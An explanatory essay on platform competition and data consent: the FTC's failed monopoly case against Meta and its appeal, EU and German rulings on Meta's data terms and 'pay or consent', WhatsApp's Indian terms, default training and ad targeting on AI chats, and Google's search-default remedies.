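During three outages, people spent more time on other apps. When Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most use, followed by YouTube, while Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. When YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018, people spent 7% more time on Facebook. When TikTok shut down in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, time on Instagram rose by 58% or 72% and time on Facebook rose by 10% or 12%, depending on the measure.

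India's 2020 ban on TikTok provided a longer test. List compared India with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose use of Meta's apps had followed the same pattern before the ban. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, with no change in the control. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and by about 25% in the control, so the ban appears to have doubled the time Indians spent on Instagram.

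Instagram launched Reels, its copy of TikTok's short videos, in India within days of the ban and before most other countries, so part of Instagram's increase may be due to the new feature. The increase is good evidence that Reels and TikTok compete, but weaker evidence that TikTok competes with posts from friends.

More generally, outages and bans show what people use when an app is unavailable, but those substitutes may not keep the app's owner from raising prices by 5%. Boasberg conceded that none of the evidence was a true test of a 5% increase. He relied on the size and consistency of the shifts, and noted that the FTC had offered no measurements of substitution of its own.

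Meta's own losses are more convincing evidence of competition from TikTok, because they occurred without any outage. In 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had installed TikTok spent 17–26% less time on Facebook as a result. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and gave up advertising revenue because Reels carried fewer advertisements. Meta would be unlikely to do this unless it saw TikTok as a threat.

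The FTC warned of the Cellophane fallacy, named after a 1956 case about the wrapping material. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to look elsewhere, so at that price even poor substitutes appear to compete with it. Boasberg replied that ads, the main "price" of the apps, had little effect on how much people used them. Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time on Facebook.

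### Fewer posts from friends

The FTC also argued that Meta was competing in two markets, so Reels might compete with TikTok while friends' posts still had no substitute.

Boasberg rejected this because people had started moving from Facebook and Instagram to TikTok before Reels existed. The apps had also changed. Americans now spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They write fewer public posts, and many have friend lists full of people they no longer know. When Facebook raised or lowered the amount of friends' content in some feeds by 20%, people spent about the same amount of time on the app. Giving people Reels increased their time on Instagram by almost 50%.

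However, the time users spend on friends' posts is a poor measure of how much they value those posts. A user may take a few seconds to read that a cousin has had a baby, news they would hate to miss, and then spend half an hour watching strangers cook. An experiment that removes a fifth of friends' posts also can't show what people would do if all of them disappeared.

Much of the sharing between friends had moved to private messages. By 2018, Facebook's users were sending 63 messages for every post. Messaging still has a strong direct network effect, and Meta owns both Messenger and WhatsApp. But both sides agreed that WhatsApp was outside the market in dispute, so the ruling mostly leaves open how strongly WhatsApp locks in its users.

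### The ruling and the appeal

On 18 November 2025 Boasberg ruled that Meta has no monopoly now. The FTC sued under a law that allows an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and he read this as requiring monopoly power in the present. He thought TikTok clearly belonged in the market and YouTube did too, though he called YouTube more debatable. Without YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54% of time spent and 62% of daily users. Boasberg found even these shares too low, because courts have rarely found a monopoly below about 65% or 70%.

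The judge did not decide whether Meta was a monopoly when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, or whether the purchases were lawful. He accepted that personal social networking might have been a separate market then, or as late as 2020, when the FTC sued.

The appeal centres on the date at which Meta's power should be measured. The FTC filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 and argued in its opening brief in May that the judge should have assessed Meta's power as of the start of the suit, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*. Boasberg's reading fits the words of the statute, but it lets a company benefit from a long case if new rivals appear before the trial, even if its earlier purchases kept other rivals out for years.

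The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit organisation that supports the FTC in the appeal, also disputes the market definition. It argues that Boasberg should have begun with the narrowest possible market and added apps one at a time, and that he relied on price rises ranging from 12% to infinity instead of 5%. Boasberg thought that Meta's profits could not come from a monopoly over friends' posts, since they held up as the apps moved towards video. The institute argues that profits that survived TikTok's arrival suggest that TikTok does not restrain Meta much. High profits are consistent with both explanations, so they can't show which is right.

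The institute's point about the purchases themselves is harder to answer. A company without monopoly power would gain little by spending billions to remove one or two possible rivals, because plenty of others would remain. This supports the view that Facebook was dominant when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but it does not show whether it still was in 2025.

The attorneys general of Texas, 27 other states and the District of Columbia have sided with the FTC, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) have sided with Meta. In its August brief, Meta stressed that friends' posts make up less than 15% of posts in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Both numbers come from Boasberg's ruling and exclude private messages. The ruling also mentions a count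 of 25% for Facebook, which may include posts that friends reshared.

MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC again asked the appeals court in October to revive the case. The appeal is still pending. Even if the FTC wins, the court may send the case back to Boasberg instead of ordering a sale.

### Students who wanted everyone to leave

Boasberg treated the time people spend on Reels as a sign that Meta was giving them what they want. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment by the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth, casts doubt on that inference. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. They then asked how much the students would pay,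 or need to be paid, for most students at their university, themselves included, to deactivate together. Some of the choices could have real consequences, so it was in the students' interest to answer honestly.

On average, users wanted to be paid $59 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone quit TikTok and $10 to have everyone quit Instagram.

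In the earlier example of two messaging apps, users were stuck because none of their friends were on the better app. Here the alternative was having no app at all, which many students preferred as long as they weren't the only one without it. Someone who leaves alone still hears others talk about the videos, and misses the jokes and the plans. The app can therefore make non-users worse off, which keeps people on it even if they don't enjoy it much.

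The effect was larger for TikTok, even though it mostly shows videos by strangers. People still seem to care whether their friends are watching, even if, as Boasberg reasoned, apps built around recommended videos depend less on having friends who post. The study covered students and a break of only four weeks, so the amounts may not apply to older people or a permanent shutdown.

### Selling the apps or connecting them

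A forced sale of Instagram and WhatsApp would not require users to do anything. Facebook has about 240 million monthly users in the United States and Instagram about 225 million, so most people who use one use the other. After a sale, they would still find the same friends in both apps, but the owners would compete for their time. If Facebook added too many advertisements, Instagram could gain some of that time by showing fewer.

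However, each app would keep its own network after a sale, so a new competitor would face almost the same obstacle as before. A sale would not help the students who wanted everyone to leave, and two competing owners might work even harder to keep them watching. Separating companies that have shared staff and technology for over a decade would also be expensive.

Interoperability addresses the network effect more directly. If people can message their WhatsApp friends from a new app, the app doesn't need to win over those friends first. Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets conduct rules for the largest platforms, requires this of the two messaging services it covers, WhatsApp and Messenger. Since March 2024, Meta has had to connect rivals that ask, starting with text, images, voice messages, videos and files between two people. Group chats come next, then voice and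 video calls by 2027. The connection must preserve end-to-end encryption, which prevents the companies from reading the messages. Article 7 does not cover the feeds of Facebook or Instagram.

Uptake has been small. In November 2025, 20 months after the duty took effect, Meta announced that two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, would be the first to connect to WhatsApp in Europe. Signal and Threema, established apps known for privacy, had said they would not connect, because they did not want to weaken the protection they offer. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility, but the model leaves out small firms that attract users mainly by handling data differently from the large one.

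The effect is also limited because WhatsApp users must choose to turn on messages from other apps. In the earlier example, App A was worth 8 and App B, without any friends, was worth 5. If every friend on App A accepted messages from App B, the first person to move would get 5 + 5 = 10 and would gain immediately. If only a share *s* of them accepted, App B would be worth 5 + 5*s*, which is more than 8 only when *s* is above 60%. With a switching cost of 1 point, the threshold is 80%. Most WhatsApp users have little reason to change a setting for an app that none of their friends use yet, so a new app still has to persuade people to join and their friends on WhatsApp to accept its messages. Turning the connection on by default would make this much easier, but it would also let strangers and spammers on other apps reach people who had never agreed to hear from them.

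## Facebook's all-or-nothing data terms and the default use of AI chats

Facebook usually used personal data by default, whereas WhatsApp leaves messages from other apps off until users turn them on. People had to find a setting to stop Facebook from using their data, and for some uses no such setting existed. New members accepted a single set of terms, which covered what they posted, what they did on Instagram and which other websites they visited. Anyone who objected only to the tracking on other websites had to accept it or do without Facebook.

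This is bundling applied to permissions. In the messaging example, App A was worth 8 points to a user whose friends were all there, and App B, without friends, was worth 5. Suppose App A's owner wants to use personal data in four ways, each of which reduces the app's value to the user by 0.6 points through lost privacy. If the owner asks about each use separately, the user refuses all four and keeps the 8 points. If the owner requires users to accept all four or leave, the user accepts, because App A is still worth 8 − 2.4 = 5.6 points, more than App B's 5.

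People also accept terms because they never look at them. In April 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By most estimates the majority refused, though many of them had put up with tracking for years when nobody asked. Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022 as a result of Apple's change.

A user may accept bad terms because leaving is too hard or because they haven't noticed them. More competition should help users who find it too hard to leave, but it may do little for those who haven't noticed the terms.

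### The privacy settings of December 2009

Around 8 December 2009, Facebook began making public some information that users had restricted, including their friend lists, profile pictures and the pages they followed. According to the FTC's complaint, reprinted in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, every user had to click through a "Privacy Wizard", in which Facebook promised "more control". For ten types of information, such as photos and birthdays, users could choose between the settings Facebook recommended and their "Old Settings".

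Choosing the old settings did not restore the restrictions on information that Facebook had just made public. A cautious user who chose them every time would naturally think that nothing had changed. The newly public information included friend lists, which could reveal someone's sexual orientation or political views to an employer or a government. Facebook soon brought back a setting for friend lists, but put it where users were unlikely to find it. The FTC called the change unfair as well as deceptive, because Facebook applied new rules to information that people had supplied under the old ones.

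Before the change, about 586,000 of Facebook's roughly 350 million users, or about one in 600, had blocked their friends' apps from reading anything in their profiles. The rest were not necessarily content with this access. The FTC pointed out that Facebook labelled the link to this setting as a way to control the applications "you use". People who used no apps had no reason to click on it, although their friends' apps could read their data.

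Facebook settled without paying a fine, and the FTC made the order final in August 2012. Facebook had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get users' consent before overriding their settings, and accept outside privacy assessments for 20 years.

In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken this order. Facebook had again told people that they could limit information to their friends while letting those friends' apps read it. It had also targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people gave for account security. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month's revenue at its 2018 rate, to set up a privacy committee on its board, and to have Mark Zuckerberg certify its compliance every quarter. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left Facebook free to collect and combine data much as before. Meta has since argued in court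 that a federal judge, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

Both orders dealt mainly with broken promises, so a company that openly stated all-or-nothing terms from the start and never changed them would have faced little risk from either.

### Germany's case against combining data

On 6 February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook from making membership conditional on the right to combine a user's Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites. Facebook collected the outside data through its "Like" buttons and through tools that visitors could not see. The authority did not object to Facebook collecting data from the use of Facebook itself, because a network funded by advertising needs a lot of it.

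The Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook, Exploitative business terms pursuant to Section 19(1) GWB* (2019) reports that Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of social networks in Germany, and that direct network effects made it hard for them to leave. Several rivals had closed or were about to, including Google+ and StudiVZ, which had led the German market before Facebook arrived. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires consent to be free. The Bundeskartellamt concluded that people had not consented freely if they clicked "agree" only because they could not otherwise use a dominant network.

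Facebook argued that it needed the data to provide a personalised service. The Bundeskartellamt replied that on this reasoning a company could justify any data collection by designing its product around it. The authority also saw harm to competitors. The extra data made Facebook's advertising more precise, which made it harder for a new network to earn enough to survive.

The authority left YouTube, Snapchat and Instagram out of the market, much as the FTC later left out YouTube and TikTok in its case over Instagram and WhatsApp. The German authority added that Meta's services would still have far exceeded the country's threshold for presuming dominance if the market had included YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter, WhatsApp and Instagram. TikTok was still new in Germany at the time.

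The weak point in the case was the link between Facebook's dominance and its terms. Plenty of small companies also use sweeping terms, so Facebook might have been able to impose its own even without a dominant position. The Bundeskartellamt held that it did not have to prove that dominance had made the terms possible. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf disagreed and suspended the order in August 2019. It thought that users who accepted the terms without reading them did so out of indifference, not because of Facebook's market power.

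In June 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice put the order back into force. The court stressed that Facebook gave users no choice but the version with outside data, although many would have preferred one without it. It reasoned that some company would probably have offered such a version in a competitive market. This is a better argument than the claim that dominance makes consent worthless, because its prediction can be compared with other markets, including the one for AI assistants.

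The Düsseldorf court then referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 4 July 2023 in case C-252/21. The ruling, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), allows competition authorities to examine whether a dominant company's terms break the GDPR, provided that they cooperate with the data protection authorities. The EU court also held that a company can call data necessary for its contract with users only if the contract's main purpose would be impossible without it.

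The court held that a dominant network can obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an "important factor" in deciding whether users gave it freely, and the company has to prove that they did. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need without losing the service. According to *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundeskartellamt*, a summary by the law firm Fieldfisher, the court said the company should offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary, for an appropriate fee".

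Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024, five years and eight months after the original decision. Users in Europe can now keep their Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp accounts separate. Meta (2026) states in its compliance report that those who do so lose features such as posting to two apps at once, but that the apps otherwise work as before. If that is right, Facebook did not need the combined data to run the basic service.

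### Pay or consent

The GDPR allows companies to use personal data on several legal grounds, including consent. Meta first tried two others for behavioural advertising, which targets people according to what they do online, as *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (General Court of the European Union, 2026) recounts. Meta said that it needed the data to perform its contract with users, but in December 2022 Ireland's data protection authority told it to stop relying on this ground. In April 2023 Meta instead claimed a "legitimate interest", which does not require asking users.

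Norway's authority objected. In October 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, ordered Ireland to ban behavioural advertising on either ground throughout the European Economic Area. Meta challenged the ban and lost on 9 December 2026. The General Court found that users could not reasonably have expected such use of their data without their consent, and that Meta had not shown that less intrusive methods would fail. Meta can still appeal on points of law.

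That left consent as Meta's legal basis for personalised advertising. In November 2023 Meta gave Europeans a choice between paying for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements and using them free with fully personalised advertisements. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone. The court's mention of an appropriate fee appeared to allow this, but critics called the arrangement "pay or consent". Users still had no free version with less tracking.

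The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse to have their data combined. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for failing to do so. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* explains that the fine covered only the period from March 2024, when the duty began, to November 2024, when Meta added a free option with less personalised advertisements. The fine was about half a day of Meta's 2024 revenue, so the threat of further, periodic penalties probably mattered more.

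Meta offered the new option only in a second choice. Users first chose between paying and seeing advertisements, and a screen then told them they were "all set". In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, considers it highly likely that the vast majority never reached the choice between the two kinds of advertising. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025) reported that the Commission had told Meta to rework the model further.

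Meta agreed in December 2025 to revise the screens. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first effective choice of its kind on Meta's networks. Since January 2026, users who choose advertisements have been asked to choose between personalised and less personalised ones. Meta said that from March they could no longer dismiss the question.

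BEUC welcomed the removal of the "all set" screen but objected to most of the rest. Users still see the less personalised option only after deciding whether to pay. Meta appears to preselect the personalised option for people who never changed it, and it interrupts users of the less personalised version with advertising breaks that are harder to skip than ordinary advertisements in a feed. The breaks may recover some of the lost revenue, but they are the clearest problem under the DMA because a service with extra interruptions is hard to call equivalent. The Commission did not close the case when it accepted Meta's commitment, and said it would gather evidence on how many people chose each version. If most users still chose personalised advertising when both versions were equally prominent and neither was preselected, Meta could fairly say that its users don't mind it.

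### WhatsApp's 2021 terms in India

When WhatsApp began sharing data with Facebook in 2016, it gave existing users 30 days to opt out of some of the sharing. In January 2021 it announced new terms that gave its roughly 500 million users in India no such choice. Users in the EU got different terms. WhatsApp first told people they would have to accept by 8 February to keep using the app, then moved the deadline to May and later said it would not delete the accounts of those who refused.

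Many people tried to leave WhatsApp. Telegram reported 25 million new users in three days, and Signal's service failed for a time because so many people were joining. Yet WhatsApp remained the main messaging app in India. Millions of users had clearly noticed the terms, which suggests that lock-in rather than inattention kept them on WhatsApp.

In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India ruled that Meta had abused its dominant position. It fined Meta ₹2.13 billion, about $25 million, and banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising. WhatsApp had to explain any sharing for other purposes and let users refuse it.

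An appeals tribunal suspended the ban in January 2025 and removed it that November, but kept the fine. It reasoned that users who could refuse the sharing did not need a ban, and it clarified in December that they must be able to refuse sharing for advertising too. Meta took the case to India's Supreme Court, where the chief justice sharply criticised the 2021 terms at a hearing in February 2026. Like the German remedy, the tribunal's lets people refuse the data use and stay on the network, so they don't risk losing contact with friends by refusing.

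### Who pays for a free service

Meta argues that personalised advertising pays for services that people use without charge. In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, Lamb (2025), a Meta vice president, writes that nobody expects telephone or broadband companies to work for nothing, and that the Commission requires Meta to offer its less profitable version free, whatever that costs. He also accuses the Commission of ignoring the EU court's ruling, which accepted the idea of a fee.

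The complaint about compensation has some force, but Meta still earns advertising revenue from people who choose the less personalised version. The court was also interpreting the GDPR, while the DMA adds a separate duty to provide an equivalent service. The words "if necessary" also suggest that a company has to justify charging.

According to Lamb, the less personalised version uses almost 90% less data, and its advertisements produce 61–70% fewer conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants. If advertisers pay the same for each conversion, Meta loses roughly two-thirds of its revenue from each user who switches. It would lose 6–7% of its European advertising revenue if a tenth of users switched, and 61–70% if everyone did. The business would be seriously threatened only if most Europeans declined personalised advertising when given a free choice.

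Lamb's other figures are harder to interpret. He links Meta's personalised advertising to €213 billion of economic activity in the EU in 2024, but some of those sales would have happened anyway, with other advertising or none. He also reports that people closed advertisements almost 800% more often when the advertisements were less personalised, with complaints such as "irrelevant". Without the starting rate, the size of the increase is unclear. It could be from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000.

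### Training on AI chats by default

AI companies face a similar decision about whether to train later models on users' conversations. At the end of 2025, all four companies below did so by default for adults with personal accounts, although the settings change often.

| Company | How users could refuse training | What refusing involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Nothing else changed |
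| Google (Gemini) | Turn off the setting that keeps activity | Gemini also stopped saving chat history |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Turn off the training switch | Anthropic kept chats for a shorter time |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No general opt-out in the United States; an objection form in the EU | Americans had to avoid Meta AI |

Google's setting is a small example of bundled consent. A person who wants to be able to find last month's conversation has to let Google use it for training. OpenAI's first opt-out, in April 2023, worked the same way, but the company later separated chat history from training, which shows that bundling them was a design decision.

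Anthropic had been the exception until 2025, training on consumers' chats only if the user gave feedback, opted in or triggered a safety review. In August 2025 it announced new terms and asked users to decide by 28 September, a deadline it later moved to 8 October. The notice had a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch that allowed training and was already on. Anyone who clicked the button without noticing the switch agreed to training as well as the new terms. Anthropic also extended the time it keeps chats from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. The change was milder than Facebook's in 2009 because it applied only to new chats and old ones that a user resumed, and because Anthropic told users about it and let them refuse.

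The German Federal Court of Justice expected a competitive market to offer versions of a service that use less data. This has partly happened with AI assistants. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let people refuse to have their chats used for training and keep using the product. Facebook did not offer that choice for data from outside Facebook until regulators intervened. But the one company that had not trained on chats by default dropped that policy despite competition. This supports the Düsseldorf court's point that users' inattention can produce such terms even without a dominant firm.

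Business customers get better terms than individuals, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not train on their chats by default. Businesses have their lawyers read the terms and can take large contracts elsewhere, so the AI companies compete on this point. Few individuals choose an assistant by its training policy. When someone opts out late, the company can stop using their chats in future but cannot easily remove what an existing model has learned from them.

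### Advertising based on AI chats

Besides training on conversations with Meta AI, Meta began on 16 December 2025 to use them to choose the advertisements and posts it shows people on its social networks. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking, for example, may see advertisements for boots. The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* reports that this includes voice conversations as well as text.

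Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*, that users cannot opt out of having their AI chats used for ad personalization. They can only stop talking to the assistant. Meta initially left out the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Fortune's *Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025) reports that it also excluded conversations from before the starting date. This avoided the kind of retroactive change that the FTC had objected to in 2009. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* adds that Meta would not use WhatsApp conversations for the time being. Meta said it would not target people by sensitive topics such as religion and health.

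That last promise matters more for chats than for most social media data. Liking a page about running reveals a hobby, but asking an assistant how to train with a bad knee and no money for a doctor also reveals an injury and financial difficulty. To keep the promise, Meta must detect sensitive topics automatically, and a question about running shoes after an operation could count as either health or shopping.

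OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It let users turn off personalisation, and people on the free version could avoid advertisements by accepting fewer messages a day. That trade resembles Meta's advertising breaks in Europe, because both companies make the more private or less commercial version a little worse.

The main difference from Facebook is that a user loses less by leaving an AI assistant. Suppose two assistants are each worth 5 points before any loss of privacy, and switching between them loses the user 1 point. If the first company imposes the terms from the earlier example, which take away 2.4 points, a user who notices will switch to a rival whose terms take away less than 1.4. The user's friends don't have to switch too, and the user can choose to take only the medical questions elsewhere.

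This protection depends on rivals offering better terms. If both companies' terms subtract 2.4 points, the user gains nothing by switching assistants and stays even without lock-in. An assistant's stored memory of its user also makes switching harder. Meta has a further advantage because it puts its assistant inside Instagram and WhatsApp, which people already use. But they can ignore Meta AI and still stay in touch with their friends, so the network does not force them to accept these particular terms.

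The Bundeskartellamt's theory would therefore be hard to apply to most AI companies, which cannot make people choose between withholding their data and staying in touch with their friends. Rules about the default use of chats would suit these companies better. Requiring companies to ask a separate, neutral question before using chats for training or advertising would also protect people who never read the terms, whether or not the company is dominant.

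## Google's paid search defaults and the value of user data

Few people change a default, whether it is a privacy setting or a search engine. Google has paid phone makers, browser companies and mobile carriers billions of dollars a year to be their default search engine. In August 2024, in *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law by using exclusive contracts of this kind to keep its monopoly. The Department of Justice, which sued in 2020, says that for years Google handled about 90% of US searches.

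Google argued that people use it because it is the best search engine. The government replied that Google had become better partly because the contracts making it the default brought it so many users to learn from. If that is right, the chatbot company with the most users could improve faster than its rivals in the same way.

### How one payment funded the next

In 2021 Google spent $26.3 billion on contracts for default placement, almost four times all its other search costs combined. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022. About half of all US searches came through browsers and phones covered by these contracts. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had installed themselves, where Google is also the default.

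When someone searches in Safari on an iPhone, Google records the search terms and what the person clicks. If people who search for "jaguar speed" keep skipping the pages about cars and clicking one about the animal, Google can move that page up for the next person. Better results bring people back, and their searches produce more data, which creates a data feedback loop. A larger audience also attracts more advertisers, whose money pays for Google's next contract with Apple, which creates a second loop.

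Google's rivals had far less data. Mehta found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all of them combined, and 19 times as many on phones. Microsoft's Bing would need over 17 years to collect the user data that Google collects in 13 months.

Google's rivals also had less money to offer. Google gave Apple 36% of the advertising revenue from Safari searches, so a payment of $20 billion implies revenue of about $56 billion. If a rival earned half as much per search, the same traffic would bring it $28 billion, and it would have to pay Apple 71% of that to match Google's offer.

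In 2020 Google projected that without the Safari default it would lose 60–80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices and more than $28 billion in net revenue. But Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Microsoft could not have offered Apple enough money to switch to Bing, and Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine. The ruling therefore left open how much of Google's share came from its quality and how much from users never considering an alternative.

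### Paying Google users to try Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment designed to separate these explanations. In spring 2024, the economists recruited Americans who searched on desktop computers, 96% of whom mainly used Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 people kept it installed to the end.

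The researchers randomly divided the Google users into groups. They asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two days and then left them alone. They offered a larger group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose a default.

| What Google users received | Bing's share of searches during the paid period | Bing's share at the end |
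|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant (control group) | – | 1% |
| A request to choose a default | – | 2.5% |
| An offer of $10 for two days on Bing | 73% | 40% |
| An offer of $1–25 for two weeks on Bing, then a request to choose | 60% | 22% |

When asked to choose a search engine, only 1.2% of Google users picked Bing, so hardly any of them were using Google just because the setting was a nuisance to change. But a third of those who switched to Bing for two weeks kept it when asked to choose. In a later survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Bing users who tried Google changed their minds much less, presumably because they already knew Google.

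The default therefore helped Google mainly by keeping people from ever trying Bing, though inattention also mattered. Of the people who still used Bing long after the two days they were paid to use it, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found switching too much effort, while 38% preferred Bing.

The gap between 40% and 22% in the table overstates the role of inattention, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. Among those who accepted, Bing's share after two months was 46% in the two-day group and 35% in the two-week group.

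Many people cared little which search engine they used, since an offer of $1 brought Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks. Others cared a lot, and even $25 raised it only to 74%.

From these results the economists estimated what various changes would do to Bing's 11% share of US desktop searches:

- If everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise to 24%.
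- A choice screen in newly installed copies of Chrome would add only 1.3 percentage points.
- Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points, but people who prefer Google would be stuck with Bing. The average loss would be worth $73 per user per year.
- Making Bing the default at first and asking people to choose later would take 15 points from Google and leave users about as well off as before.

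Even in the first case Google would keep about three-quarters of the searches, so most of its lead on desktop computers reflects what people prefer. The experiment is weaker evidence about phones, where changing the default may be harder. People who answer online surveys for money may also be unusually willing to switch for $10.

### How much the extra data helps

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether better results attract users. For half of the Google users in the $10 two-week group, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points and people rated Bing lower, but Bing's share fell by only about 3.4 points. That drop could be due to chance, though the true drop could also be as large as 9 points.

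They then used Bing's internal records to follow searches that were new to Bing, and measured how often people clicked on a result as Bing collected more data. The click rate rose with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling of the data raised it by the same amount. Going from 1,000 searches to 2,000 helped as much as going from 1 million to 2 million.

On this estimate, access to all of Google's click data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. If that gave Bing ten times as much data, each doubling would add about 0.4 percentage points. The economists concluded that sharing the data would barely change market shares, though they called this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

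In an earlier study, Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little evidence that search results became less accurate when search engines shortened the time they kept search records.

User data matters more for rare searches. Tobias Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, and varied the amount of data it used while keeping its algorithm the same. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, but it fell behind on less popular searches, for which it had little data. Mehta relied on a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

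These findings are compatible. Bing already has plenty of data on common searches, so it gains little from more. A search engine with a thousandth of Google's data would have to double its data about ten times to catch up, which would be worth about 4 points at the rate above. Data sharing should therefore help small search engines more than Bing, but only if it includes rare searches, which are also the most likely to identify a person.

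### The remedies of 2025

In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. According to the Department of Justice, Google can no longer license an app such as its Play store on condition that a phone maker also installs one of these four products. It cannot make payments for one app depend on the placement of another, or stop a partner from also offering a rival search engine, browser or AI product. It also cannot make payments conditional on a partner keeping one of the four products in place for more than a year.

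Google can still pay to be the default. The one-year limit gives rivals a chance to bid every year, but it does not help them earn more from each search. In the Safari example, the rival would still have to give up 71% of its revenue to match Google.

Google also has to give certain competitors a one-time copy of part of its search index (its record of pages on the web) and some of the data on searches and clicks that it uses to rank results. They can buy search results and search advertisements from Google while they build their own systems.

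On 5 December 2025, Mehta, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, entered the final judgment and issued an opinion that settled who can receive Google's data. A "qualified competitor" must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete with Google. It must prove this again every year. The government called the yearly check red tape, but Mehta feared that a company might get the data and then drop its plans, and that an audit would reveal this too late. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to qualify easily.

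The judge refused to order a sale of Chrome, partly because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts. He also refused to require choice screens, which the experiment suggests would have achieved little. Nor did he make Google share its advertising data, because the government had not shown how that would increase competition.

The judge refused to ban the payments because a ban would have harmed other companies. Mozilla, for example, gets most of its revenue from Google and uses that money to develop the Firefox browser. A ban could also have made Google richer, since it would have saved Google about $20 billion a year if Apple had kept it as the default anyway.

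### Why generative AI changed the outcome

In 2024 Mehta did not expect AI to replace search any time soon. By the remedies trial in spring 2025, chatbots were answering many of the questions that people used to type into Google. Cue testified that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in April 2025, and he attributed the drop to AI. Google said its total searches were still growing.

Mehta called generative AI a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines, so he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini to keep Google from using its dominance in search to win the chatbot market. He also let AI companies receive the data. But he saw less need for drastic measures because he thought these companies had more money and better technology to challenge Google than almost any search company in decades.

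The parties then argued about which AI products the judgment covered. The government's definition included anything that used generative AI, which would have covered features of Gmail and Google Photos. Mehta limited it to products, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics.

Restraint makes sense if chatbots will take users from Google. The risk is that Google will use its search profits and the defaults it can still buy to win the chatbot market too.

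### The appeals

Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states also want a ban on default payments. They argue that without one Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

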